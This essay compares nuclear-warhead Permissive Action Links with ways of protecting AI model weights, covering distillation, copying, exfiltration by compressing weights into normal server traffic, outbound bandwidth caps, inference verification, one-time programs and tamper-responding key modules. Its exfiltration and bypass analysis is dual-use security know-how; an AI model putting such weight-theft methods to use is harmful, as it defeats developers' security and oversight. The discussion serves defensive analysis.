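The bombs of the early 1950s could not have had a tamper-detecting skin, because soldiers had to open them. In 1952 and 1953, Stevens was an Army officer in the first battalion to handle nuclear artillery and missile warheads. His crews assembled the components, installed the detonators and then tested the electrical connections. His last task before firing was to insert the nuclear capsule and swap a green "safe" plug for a red "arm" plug. The batteries lasted less than a month once charged, so crews left them out until they were preparing for a strike.

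The crews also had to understand the wiring. In training, instructors put what Stevens calls "fiendishly clever" faults into the circuits and left the technicians to find them. A weapon that destroyed itself when opened would have been useless to these people, and they already knew most of what a skilled intruder would want to know. Crawford says more generally that a weapon soldiers must assemble in the field can't have strong protection against tampering.

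Early weapons did have a good safeguard, though. A civilian from the Atomic Energy Commission kept the fissile capsules, and anyone planning to misuse a bomb had to get one from him first. Factory sealing removed that safeguard, so weapons needed an internal lock. It also meant that crews no longer had much reason to open the weapons, which made a destructive lock practical.

### From Livermore's idea to weapons in service

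Livermore's scientists chose self-disablement in 1961, but not all their colleagues were enthusiastic. That year the three weapons laboratories were writing a joint report on safety, and Stevens was assigned to get Livermore to remove a section promoting its "extreme version of PAL". Marv Gustavson, who had written the section, toned it down but said Livermore would withdraw its endorsement of the report if pressed to go further. Only one recommendation survived, that the laboratories should investigate ways to make weapons more tamper-resistant.

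Wiesner's memorandum to Kennedy, the basis of *NSAM 160*, helps to explain why simpler locks went into service first. He listed four aims:

- protecting weapons from a deranged individual;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis;
- making sure that nobody could use a weapon seized by force.

Only the fourth required the self-destructing weapon that he said needed further development. A lock without that feature could partly achieve the other three, and the laboratories could supply one quickly.

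The Atomic Energy Commission moved the Livermore work to Sandia in mid-1963. Stein and Feaver write that by 1964 the designers had shown the approach would work. According to Stevens, Sandia finished developing the technology by mid-1965, but shelved it and disbanded the design team because no weapon programme had asked for it. The technology eventually went into weapons with the later types of PAL, categories D and F.

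Even then, adoption was slow. By Stein and Feaver's count, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks in 1981, twenty years after Livermore began work. What happens when a thief tampers with a PAL therefore depends on which kind it is.

### Wrong codes and deliberate disablement

Entering too many wrong codes can also disable a weapon, if it has a *limited-try* feature that counts them and shuts the lock. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, lists this feature for later versions of category B and for the categories after it.

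Suppose an attacker can enter one code a minute. Without a limit on attempts, he can try all 10,000 four-digit codes in a week and all the six-digit codes in a little under two years. If the lock allows only ten attempts (an invented number), his chance of finding a particular six-digit code is 1 in 100,000, however long he has. Modern PALs accept several arming codes, so that one message can unlock one group of weapons and not another, and this raises his chance slightly. If six codes were valid at once, his chance would be 6 in 100,000. Category F PALs use twelve-digit codes, which reduce his chance by another factor of a million.

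Entering too many wrong codes now has more severe consequences. In category B, the lockout lasted until somebody reset the device. Stein and Feaver report that in categories D and F it leaves the weapon permanently inoperative, as an attempted bypass does. Treating the two alike makes some sense, since a person who has run out of guesses may well try to bypass the lock next.

The owner can also disable a weapon on purpose. In the early 1960s this meant blowing it up or burning it. Troops in Europe practised using explosive charges to destroy their weapons in case a site was about to be overrun. Stevens watched some of these exercises and found them impressively efficient. When he thought about them afterwards, he was astonished at the damage a real demolition would have done to the surroundings, even though he did not yet know anything about how plutonium spreads.

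Command disablement is a quieter alternative. Stevens defines it as a way to put one or more parts out of action "for a time delay against a specific threat", which suggests that at least some versions were not meant to be permanent. Crawford thinks an unauthorised user would find the damage very hard to repair without the technicians and equipment of Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads.

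### What is left of a disabled weapon

Tampering with a PAL disables the weapon without destroying it, so the word "self-destruct", which descriptions of PALs often use, is misleading. Stein and Feaver's "permanently inoperative" weapon goes back to the plant for reassembly, so it must still be worth reassembling. It has lost working parts, or the way they fit together, and a thief can't repair that in a makeshift workshop.

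A disabled warhead still contains roughly the same amount of fissile material, because plutonium and enriched uranium are metals that a protective system cannot use up without a nuclear reaction. To make a weapon from them, a thief would have to recover the metal and build a new device around it. That takes many of the skills and facilities of a state weapons programme, but he would not have to produce the metal, which is the hardest part.

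American policy doesn't seem to treat a stolen warhead as safely dealt with just because it has a good lock. The Department of Defense's two basic rules for guarding nuclear weapons are to deny unauthorised people access to them and, if that fails, to take "any and all actions necessary" to regain control immediately. The department that builds the weapons also maintains measures for recovering stolen ones. These rules cover every weapon, including those without self-disabling protection, so they don't prove that officials distrust that protection.

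### Could a national laboratory get round it?

Stein and Feaver claim that, for categories D and F, someone could have the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical ability of a national laboratory and still be unable to detonate it without the code.

Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with what they say about reassembly. The American laboratories and the weapons plant can together restore a disabled weapon, so an adversary with similar abilities could presumably do it too, given time. The claim makes more sense if it means that a thief can't fire the weapon without rebuilding it. That hardly matters for a state that already makes warheads, but it matters a great deal for a terrorist group, or for an army unit that wants to use the weapon this week.

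Stein and Feaver present even this narrower claim as other people's belief, introducing it with "It is currently believed". Those people had presumably designed the protection or worked with it.

Official descriptions are more modest. The Department of Defense wrote in its 1996 manual that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, and that active protection systems "may detect" attempts to tamper. Admiral Gerald Miller told a House subcommittee in 1976 that the devices were meant to reduce the *probability* of an unauthorised detonation. This doesn't refute Stein and Feaver. The manual had to cover every kind of PAL, including older ones that an intruder could wire around, so "delay" could be a fair summary of the whole family. Sandia National Laboratories now makes a bolder claim, that it applies "threat-independent design principles" to assure security in all situations, but this describes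 its approach to design and comes with no test results.

The laboratories tested PALs by attacking them, which Sandia called "blackhatting". Engineers gave a prototype of the first coded switch to codebreakers at the National Security Agency, who spent about two weeks trying to find the code and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same Sandia division as the switch's inventor, was not satisfied with this. He ran his own experiments and picked the lock, which was the first success for blackhatting.

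Kane attacked an early switch and found its code instead of bypassing it, so his attack provides little direct evidence about the later barriers. It does show how weak the evidence from a failed attack can be. Stevens suggests that an attacker's knowledge of the technology may matter more than independence from the designers. If he is right, the best people to test Stein and Feaver's claim are insiders with drawings and a laboratory, the adversary the claim describes.

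Sandia then hired two outside firms to attack the candidate designs between 1963 and 1965, and set up a permanent group of its own. These teams had no agreed standard to test against. Stevens writes that when the work began, nobody had defined the threats or the proper responses to them, whereas safety engineers would soon have Walske's one-in-a-million figure to debate. The teams also did not examine how people store and transmit the codes, though a thief who bribes someone for the code does not need to defeat the barrier.

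Outsiders can't check the results, because the Department of Energy (2010) strictly limits access to information that could significantly help an adversary detonate a weapon. Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, concluded from the open literature that the newest PALs apparently cannot be bypassed. His agreement adds little, because he relied largely on the same few publications, including Stein and Feaver's. He admitted at the end of his research that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work. He has suggested several possible internal designs, but he labels them hypotheses, so they aren't evidence either way.

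More usefully, he observes that if the lock and the flight sensors both sit behind the barrier, someone who gets through it without setting it off has bypassed them all. Whether anyone can defeat the PAL then depends on whether they can get through the barrier undetected, and the barrier is probably the most closely guarded part of the design.

In 1971 the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union, which turned it down. The offer mildly supports the designers, because officials would hardly have made it if they had thought that understanding a PAL was enough to defeat it. But the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and little need to make a stolen American one work, so the offer may have risked very little.

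The claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. Skilled people tried hard to defeat the early designs, and no public account describes anyone defeating a category F device, although any such success would be secret.

### Disarming the owner

If a weapon ruins itself when someone tampers with it, an enemy can ruin it just by setting off that protection, without having to steal or understand it.

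The Department of Energy plainly regards this as a threat, since its secrecy rule also covers information that would help an adversary "to deny the authorized use" of a weapon. The limited-try feature is the simplest example. A saboteur who can reach the place where the crew enters the code needs no skill to trigger it by entering wrong codes, and a frightened crew could trigger it by mistake.

The barrier is harder to design because it must react to an intruder but not to the conditions of war. Donald Cotter, one of the Sandia engineers behind the first PALs, wrote in 1987 that the protective structure senses X-rays, which an intruder might use to look inside. But a nuclear explosion gives off much of its energy as X-rays, and military planners have considered using them against incoming warheads. Bellovin points out that a barrier that reacts to X-rays could therefore let a defender disable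 weapons from a distance.

Occasional false alarms would be tolerable. If 5,000 protected weapons each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of disabling themselves for no reason, the plant would get one back every two years on average. Deliberate triggering by an enemy is far worse because a single burst, or a trick that works on one type of barrier, might disable every weapon within reach at once, when the owner needs them.

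Military officers feared from the beginning that PALs would make weapons less reliable. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had recommended the devices, also came to worry that the government might put them in all its weapons before anyone had experience operating them.

Designers and officials have several partial answers. One is to leave the protection out, as on some American weapons. The Department of Defense doesn't explain why, but the Navy's practice suggests that location is one consideration. For decades, Navy weapons had no working PALs at sea, where capture was unlikely and a submarine might have trouble receiving a code.

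Another approach is to have a person trigger the disablement, as in command disablement. This leaves no sensor for an enemy to fool, but it fails if the guards are dead or working with the thief.

Timing also helps a little. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally once the weapon is irrevocably on its way, but that a PAL should open as soon as possible after a valid order arrives. A crew that enters the code early has time to deal with a fault. A defender would also want to know whether the barrier stays active after the PAL is open, which is a separate question.

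The Department of Defense also bars anyone with access to the most sensitive use-control information from the two-person teams that may handle a weapon, so people who know how to set off or avoid the protection should not be handling it. The published accounts leave out how the barrier distinguishes drilling from a nearby explosion, presumably because an enemy could use a good explanation to trigger it.

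## Why the principle needs an object that cannot be copied

A thief gets one chance at a self-disabling warhead, because he has no spare to practise on and setting off the protection leaves him nothing to attack. PAL designers could take this for granted because nobody can duplicate a warhead. AI weights, however, are files that anyone can copy, and copying two terabytes of them from one fast drive to another takes under ten minutes.

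The argument that tampering destroys a capability has four premises:

1. The capability sits in this one object.
2. Every route to using it passes through the lock.
3. Tampering ruins a part that the attacker cannot cheaply replace.
4. Nobody can undo a failed attempt.

A warhead satisfies all four, at least against anyone without a weapons programme. Weights in an ordinary file satisfy none of them.

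### Testing weights against the premises

A thief who steals one warhead has no other working weapon, even though thousands remain in the stockpile. But a company that serves an AI model loads the same weights onto many machines and keeps backups and versions saved during training. If one of these copies is ruined, the others still work.

A developer can also copy some of a model's capability without its weights, through *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers until the two give similar ones. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American security agencies say that six China-based companies used distillation on a large scale to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report, attributes much of the apparent progress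 of Chinese models to capabilities extracted from American ones. Neither account settles how much of the capability is transferred. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that distilled models typically perform significantly worse than the model they learned from. But a lock on the weights does not stop distillation, because the model runs normally throughout.

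A warhead's lock controls a step that detonation requires, but the arithmetic that runs a model doesn't depend on any lock. A developer can write a program that requires a password before it loads the weights, but a thief who has the file can load it with another program. The refusals that companies train into their models don't help either. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" once users have the weights. Encryption does prevent every program from running the model without the key, as long as no unencrypted copy of the weights exists.

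A thief who ruins a warhead's electronics can't order new ones, but a thief who ruins a weights file can replace it with another copy. Even without a copy, partial damage may take little training to repair. Brown and colleagues compressed a small language model, with 1.5 billion weights, to about a fourteenth of its size, then trained it briefly to recover what it had lost. The repaired model scored 54.9 per cent on a standard test of knowledge, against 56.5 per cent for the original, and the repair used about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same repair. Careful compression differs from damage, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a mechanism meant to ruin weights would have to erase them thoroughly.

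Undoing a failed attempt on a warhead takes the weapons plant. For a file, it takes a backup.

### Three imagined cases

Suppose a machine could copy a warhead exactly, and a thief made a hundred copies before he touched the lock. The lock on each copy would work as well as the original's. He would still ruin a weapon every time he failed, but he would have another to try. And if he had copied the warhead at the factory before anyone fitted the lock, he would not have to attack the lock.

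If the owner of an encrypted file destroys the only key and no unencrypted copy exists, every copy of the file is useless to a thief. The key was the one object that mattered, and destroying it was irreversible. This case meets the premises at least as strictly as a warhead does, although the file can be copied freely. But a key is also information, so the owner has to keep it somewhere that nobody can copy it from, which is the purpose of key-erasing hardware.

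Suppose a model file ruins itself when anyone alters it. An attacker can back up the file first, then restore it after each failed attempt and try something else. Even if this works perfectly every time, he loses only the time he spent on the attempt. The mechanism may still stop him if no alteration ever gives him what he wants, but the permanence of the damage, which mattered so much in the warhead, adds nothing here.

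### How copies change the odds

Suppose that each attempt to bypass a lock succeeds with probability p and otherwise destroys the copy. An attacker with n independent copies fails overall only if every attempt fails, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. His chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance of success if p = 1% | Chance of success if p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
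| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | about 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | over 99% | 5% |
| 10,000 | almost certain | 63% |

A lock that stops 99 per cent of attempts might be good enough for a warhead, because a thief would have to steal 100 warheads to get a 63 per cent chance of firing one. To get the same chance with a file, he would only have to steal it once and restore it from a copy 99 times, which a script can do overnight if the file is small.

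The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and they may not be. If the attacker knows only one method, and it either works on every copy or on none, then extra copies don't help him. Assuming independence in that case is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two strong links that can fail from the same cause. But in practice an attacker would try something different each time and learn from his failures. Suppose that p is 1 per cent for his first 20 attempts and that what he learns raises it to 10 per cent for the next 20. Forty copies then give him a 90 per cent chance of success, compared with 33 per cent if he had learned nothing.

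A limit on wrong guesses gives little protection if a thief can copy the lock. If a lock that allows ten tries at a six-digit code were part of a file, along with its counter, he could make 100,000 copies, try ten new codes on each, and be certain to find the right one. So a counter is useful only if it is kept in something that he cannot restore from a backup.

Copying makes almost no difference when p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is small enough. A guess at a 256-bit key has about 1 chance in 10⁷⁷ of being right, and one guess on each of a trillion trillion copies would raise the overall chance only to about 1 in 10⁵³. Encryption doesn't rely on a penalty for wrong guesses, so it doesn't matter that an attacker with copies loses nothing by guessing wrong.

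A copy made before the lock was added has no lock to bypass, so p is 1. The lock is irrelevant to anyone who holds such a copy, whether a thief, an employee or the owner.

### Programs that can run only once

A simple proof shows that software alone cannot do what a self-disabling warhead does. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum proposed the *one-time program*, which a user can run on a single input of their choice and never again. *Quantum one-time programs* (Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila, 2012) defines the requirement this way: after running the program for a function f on an input x, the user must learn nothing about f(y), for any other input y, beyond what f(x) reveals. Ordinary software cannot meet this requirement, because the user can copy it before running it and then run the copy on y.

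Cryptographers can often achieve what would otherwise be impossible by assuming that some calculation is too hard for an attacker. According to *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022), a survey of the field, this doesn't work against copying, because the user of a copied program has nothing hard to calculate.

The 2008 proposal therefore adds a piece of hardware, the *one-time memory*. It holds two secret strings and lets the user read either one, but reading one erases the other. The vendor scrambles the program so that running it requires a secret string for each bit of the input. Each bit has its own one-time memory, which holds one string for a 0 and another for a 1. Reading the strings for one input erases strings needed for any other, so a copy of the scrambled program can't be run on a second input.

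All the protection against reuse comes from the one part that the user cannot copy. *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs* (Roehsner, 2017) describes such memories as special-purpose hardware that "gets physically destroyed after being used once", and says it is unclear whether anyone can build them with absolute security. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), a review of theory and experiment, found that this was still unclear.

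The construction works for any function, so in principle it covers a large AI model, but the resulting program would be too large to be practical. A trillion-weight model that uses every weight does about a trillion multiplications to produce one token (a word or part of a word). Each multiplication takes about 500 logic gates, and each gate takes 32 bytes of scrambled data. A program that produces a single token, and that the user can run only once, would therefore take up roughly 16,000 terabytes, or 8,000 times the size of the weights.

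### States that nobody can clone

An arbitrary unknown quantum state also cannot be copied, according to the no-cloning theorem, so a program stored in one might resist copying even without a barrier to protect it.

The no-cloning theorem is not enough for a one-time program, because it stops a user from copying the program but not from running it twice. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC0 Adversaries* (2025) explains that any calculation that always gives the same answer to the same input can be reversed. A user with good enough quantum equipment can run the program, read the answer while hardly disturbing the state, and then recover the original program and run it again. The designer therefore has to assume special hardware again.

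Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so this argument doesn't directly rule out single-use versions of them. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024) proposes single-use quantum tokens for programs with random outputs, and notes that the copying problem is more acute for generative AI because the software is so valuable. But what is possible depends largely on how strictly "single use" is defined. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) reports a result that rules out all but trivial one-time programs for random functions too, then looks for weaker definitions that are achievable.

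*Quantum copy protection* is less restrictive. The user may run the program as often as they like but cannot turn one working copy into two. Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, first presented in 2009, proved that this is possible for any family of functions that nobody can efficiently learn from inputs and outputs. The proof assumes a *quantum oracle*, an idealised black box that everyone can use without seeing how it works. Without the oracle, he had explicit schemes only for *point functions*, which recognise one particular input, as a password check does. Aaronson and Christiano (2012), in *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces*, concede that recognising passwords is "an extremely restricted functionality".

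Progress since then has been mixed. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) notes that Aaronson's explicit schemes lacked security proofs. It also describes a result by Prabhanjan Ananth and Rolando La Placa that rules out a fully general method. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, they construct a function that nobody can learn from its answers alone, but that a pirate can copy once they have the program itself. Schemes for many particular functions could still exist.

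*More is Less* (2026) covers pirates who start with several copies, which gave the warhead thief his advantage. In its scheme, a pirate who turns k copies into k + 1 working ones must either know enough about the function to compute it unaided or have cloned a random quantum state. The scheme still needs a public black box to evaluate the function.

None of this work comes close to protecting a large model. Aaronson's explicit schemes protect programs that recognise passwords, the broader schemes assume black boxes, and no existing quantum computer could run a trillion-weight model. Better quantum computers would still leave two obstacles. Aaronson's theorem covers only functions that people cannot learn from the functions' outputs, and distillation suggests that people can learn a good part of what a language model does that way. Developers also train models on ordinary chips, so the weights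 exist as ordinary numbers before anyone could put them into a quantum state, and whoever copied them then would not need the quantum version.

### Weights are large and slow to move

A thief still has to get the weights out of the data centre, which may be harder than copying them inside it. Few cases of stolen weights are known, in contrast to the many reports of distillation, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The report covers letters in which Congressman Ro Khanna asked five American companies for data on every known attempt. The small number of known thefts is mildly reassuring, but a company may not notice a theft, or may prefer not to announce it.

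Companies have begun to use the size of weights as a defence. Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 protections* calls these controls preliminary and says that the company's security measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of the system would be unlikely to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed.

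*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains the reasoning behind such limits. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would enforce the cap in hardware. It aims at the highest of five security levels that the research institute RAND defined in 2024, and is meant to hold against the most capable states. It keeps weights in isolated enclaves, each within a single building, and limits what can flow out even if every alarm fails. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media.

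Thiergart and colleagues say that a cap on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. To make stealing a two-terabyte model take five years, the cap would have to be about 1.1 gigabytes a day, or about 70 megabytes if the thief could compress the weights sixteenfold. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives 5,000 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes, so the lower cap would allow about 2,300 users. A service with 100 million users would send out three terabytes of plain text a day, more than the entire model. A strict cap is therefore much better suited to a model that a company uses for its own research, the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, than to a public chatbot.

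*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* finds that text compresses far better than weights, so defenders could narrow the gap by compressing legitimate traffic and lowering the cap. It also suggests a layered system in which the strongest model sends out only very short answers and a weaker model expands them into full text.

Compression also helps the thief. Brown and colleagues model one who has already broken into a server and smuggles the weights out within its normal traffic. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights, 32-fold compression and a 0.1 per cent chance each day that somebody catches him. Their formula and values give these results:

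| What the service sends its users | Compression | Days to steal the model | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | none | 6,000 | 0.2% |
| Text | 32-fold | 188 | 83% |
| Text and images | none | 118 | 89% |
| Text and images | 32-fold | under 4 | over 99% |

The thief's chance of finishing undetected is calculated in the same way as the n-copies formula, except that the defender gets the repeated attempts, one for each day the theft lasts. Sending images as well as text helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does, so a company could gain a lot by keeping image traffic off the servers that hold the weights.

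These figures are probably too favourable to the thief. The daily chance of detection is an assumption, and Brown and colleagues did not test 32-fold compression on any model close to this size. Compressing a model with seven billion weights to about a tenth of its original size cut its test score from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, while random weights scored about 27. They gave that model much less retraining than the smaller one, which may explain part of the loss. They also found signs that larger models compress more easily, but they measured how closely the weights matched, not what the model could still do.

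Defenders may be able to slow the theft of a model's weights by checking a server's answers against those the model should have produced, which leaves a thief very little room to hide data in them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested this on models of up to 30 billion weights. They estimate that it would extend the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. If the thief could compress the weights sixteenfold, 200 days would shrink to about 12.

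All these limits concern the network. Brown and colleagues exclude the insider who copies the weights to a drive and carries it out. American senators had this risk in mind when they wrote to AI companies in April 2026. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked Amazon how it vets and monitors staff with privileged access.

Size therefore partly restores the premise that the capability sits in one place, as long as the weights stay inside the building. Like the early combination locks, it only delays a thief. Once a complete copy is out, its size gives no protection. Brown and colleagues also tried hiding a watermark in the weights as tamper evidence. It would show when and where a thief took the weights, but it wouldn't get them back.

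### Weights age quickly

An attacker with a backup can restore a file but can't recover the time spent on it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that if a leak takes months or years, the thief may end up with a model that is no longer worth having. If so, a lock that holds for two years could be good enough, and failed attempts would still hurt the attacker by using up time.

How much this helps depends on what the thief wants. A company trying to catch up with its rivals gains little from a two-year-old model, especially since it can download a recent one. CBS News reports that Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published, still trails the best closed models but comes close to them on some tasks. Someone who wants a model to help write malware doesn't need the best one, and the stolen weights don't lose any capability over time, though new defences may make them less useful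 to him.

Ageing may also offer the least protection when the most consequential models are stolen. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that can automate AI research. A thief with enough hardware could use such a model to develop its successor, so the age of the stolen copy would matter less.

### Weights need scarce hardware to run

A thief needs accelerators to use stolen weights, but relatively few of them. Two terabytes of weights fit in the memory of 15 Nvidia H200 accelerators, so two standard eight-chip servers can hold them. The thief doesn't have to repeat the training, which took thousands of chips running for months.

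Many organisations already have the hardware to run capable models. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. The company used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, to analyse the attack, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the model ran on the company's own infrastructure.

People without the hardware can steal the use of someone else's. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes criminals and state-linked groups who break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there at the victim's expense. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said one case involved Chinese cyber-spies. He reported a marked rise in 2026 in a broader class of attacks that also includes selling stolen accounts. The summary doesn't give the size of the installed models, and a hijacked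 server may be too small to run the largest models.

Scarce hardware limits the scale at which a thief can use a stolen model more than it prevents him from using it at all. Running thousands of copies to automate research would take a data centre, which is hard to hide or hijack, while running one copy might take two servers. An accelerator is a physical object that nobody can copy like a file, so it could carry its own lock. Without one, it will run stolen weights just as it runs any others.

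## Encrypted weights, erasable keys and models tied to one machine

An owner who encrypts a model's weights and deletes every unencrypted copy has to guard only a 32-byte key instead of two terabytes of weights. If the key exists only in one device, and breaking into that device destroys the key, then tampering disables the model, just as a capacitor that fails in a fire disables a warhead. A thief would still have the encrypted file, but it would be less useful than the fissile material from a disabled weapon, which a state could build into a new weapon.

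### How a module erases its key

A tamper-responding module is a small computer in a sealed package that erases its secrets when someone breaks in. IBM has sold a series of them for work such as digital signatures and bank transactions. *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes the IBM 4758, a card that reached the market in August 1997. It had a 66 MHz processor, ordinary working memory, flash memory for storage, and a small amount of memory that kept its contents only while a battery powered it.

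The outer defence is a mesh of fine conducting tracks. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, by Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, describes the mesh around a later IBM card, the 4765. A flexible plastic sheet wraps the circuit board on every side and carries the tracks on four layers. On the most sensitive layer, the tracks are never more than 0.3 mm apart. Anything that goes through the sheet will very probably cut a track. Opaque resin, which is hard to drill or dissolve, adds to the protection. The track layout also differs from card to card, so an intruder who ruins one card learns less about the next.

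A circuit inside the mesh constantly measures the resistance of the tracks. The battery keeps the circuit running when the card has no other power, including during shipping to the customer.

The keys are stored in the battery-backed memory, and the circuit erases them almost immediately when it detects a broken track. As with strong and weak links, the order of events matters, because the keys must be gone before the intruder can read them. Erasing a few dozen bytes is much faster than drilling, so there should be plenty of time as long as the erasing circuit works. The keys are also lost if the battery runs flat.

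Tampering with the 4758 doesn't erase its flash memory, so Smith and Weingart encrypt bulky data before storing it there or on the host computer, and keep only the key in the battery-backed memory. In its security policy for the more recent 4770, IBM (2023) describes much the same arrangement, with sensitive data held mainly on the host. This would suit a large model well, because the time it takes to erase the key doesn't depend on how much data the key encrypts.

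A cut track is one of several triggers. When the 4758 was new, Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card also erased its secrets if it sensed radiation, abnormal voltage, or excessive heat or cold. Presumably IBM worried that such conditions could stop the sensing circuit from working.

Smith and Weingart didn't rely on tamper evidence because they feared that somebody could open a device, modify it and reassemble it so well that even trained analysts would see nothing wrong. The person who unpacks the device usually can't inspect it as an analyst would, and may be the one who tampered with it.

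### What the highest certificate covers

The American and Canadian governments certify these modules at four levels, currently under the FIPS 140-3 standard. At Level 4, the highest, the enclosure must detect penetration from any direction, with the power on or off, and the module must immediately erase any unencrypted secrets it holds. The module must also protect itself against temperatures and voltages outside its normal range.

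*Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, by Smith, Perez and colleagues, describes how the 4758 earned the world's first Level 4 certificate in November 1998, under the original version of the standard. In its policy for the 4770, IBM claims Level 4 under the second version, FIPS 140-2. NIST has moved *Certificate #4079*, for the model before the 4770, to its historical list. It gives the reason as "sunsetting", so the move reflects age and not a defect in the card.

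Modules certified to the same level can differ considerably. Immler and colleagues examined one from HP Atalla that also reached Level 4 under FIPS 140-2. It has two covers clamped together instead of a wrapped sheet, with tracks and gaps 1 mm wide that form a single loop. HP also sold a Level 3 version, and the only difference the researchers could find was that the Level 4 module also erases its secrets outside a certain temperature range.

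They also describe some certification schemes in which merely making a hole in a product doesn't count as an attack. The assessors assume that some attack will always work. They score how much effort a complete attack would take, and the product passes if the score is high enough. This is a sensible way to certify a card that protects bank transactions, but a foreign intelligence service that badly wants a model may have more than enough resources to make the required effort.

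The protection is also inconvenient. IBM specified the 4765 for operation only between 10 °C and 35 °C. Makers typically ship such modules by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs, because the heat inside a lorry could trigger erasure. The HP module uses ten batteries.

A false alarm erases the key but leaves the encrypted weights intact, so the owner needs a second copy of the key to read them again. Without one, the owner could lose the model because of a flat battery. But a second copy can also be stolen, and a thief who gets it doesn't need to tamper with the module. Owners commonly compromise by splitting the backup among several people so that none of them can rebuild the key alone. The protection then depends partly on those people, as a PAL's depends on whoever holds the codes.

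### Failures that leave the enclosure intact

Publicly known failures of these modules have often come through software. A module must accept outside commands, and if a software flaw lets a user obtain a key through them, the mesh detects nothing. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge obtained keys from a 4758 running IBM's own banking software, without disturbing the enclosure. IBM corrected the software. Researchers have also found serious flaws in other makers' firmware.

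Certificates give limited help here. IBM's policy for the 4770 applies only to the listed combinations of hardware and firmware and doesn't cover firmware updates. An operator who installs a new version to fix a flaw may be running firmware that is not yet certified.

Smith and Weingart's design had to ensure that a physical attack would destroy the card's secrets, that the secrets were unknown outside the card to begin with, and that they would stay secret even if an attacker took over the software that users can rewrite. A mesh helps only with the first requirement.

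A bank mostly avoids exposing its key because its module can do its work with the key inside the enclosure. Neither the 4758 nor the 4770 could run a large language model, so a model owner's module would have to release the key or the decrypted weights to accelerators outside the mesh. The module protects a stored model well, but once the model is running, a thief can attack the accelerators instead.

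### Keys that come from the enclosure

A weak link works passively. Immler and colleagues tried to make a module's enclosure more passive too, by deriving the key from the enclosure's physical properties.

Their cover is a sheet of flexible circuit board, 14 cm on each side in the test version, with a fine mesh of electrodes. The capacitances between the electrodes vary slightly from one cover to the next because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks the mesh for broken and shorted tracks, measures the capacitances, and uses them to derive the key that decrypts the data the device needs. No memory contains the key while the power is off, and a thief who cuts through the cover changes the capacitances that produce the key.

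Such an object is a *physical unclonable function* (PUF), meaning that its random manufacturing variations yield a key that is hard to reproduce in another object. No two measurements are exactly the same, so the factory measures each cover once, derives the key, stores "helper data" for correcting later errors, and discards the key. Whenever the device starts, it combines the helper data with a fresh measurement to recover the key.

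Immler and colleagues used a widespread commercial process to make 115 covers, which they then studied. An earlier version, from 2018, wrapped the device in an envelope but needed custom manufacturing. They say they were not aiming for absolute security. They considered only holes at least 0.3 mm across and compare their intended level of protection with Level 3, not Level 4.

With the power off, the cover works much like the capacitor in a warhead. Damaging the cover damages the key, so the device doesn't have to detect an intruder or respond to one. The cover still protects the key if the battery dies, and it can sit on a shelf for years.

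Error correction weakens the comparison, because a key that tolerates noise also tolerates some damage. Suppose a PUF yields 256 bits, of which 5 per cent, or about 13, are wrong at an average start. To fail at no more than one start in 10,000, the device must be able to correct up to 27 wrong bits. If a cut then scrambles 30 of the bits, about half of those will still be right by chance. The average number of errors therefore rises only to 26, and the device will still recover the key more than half the time.

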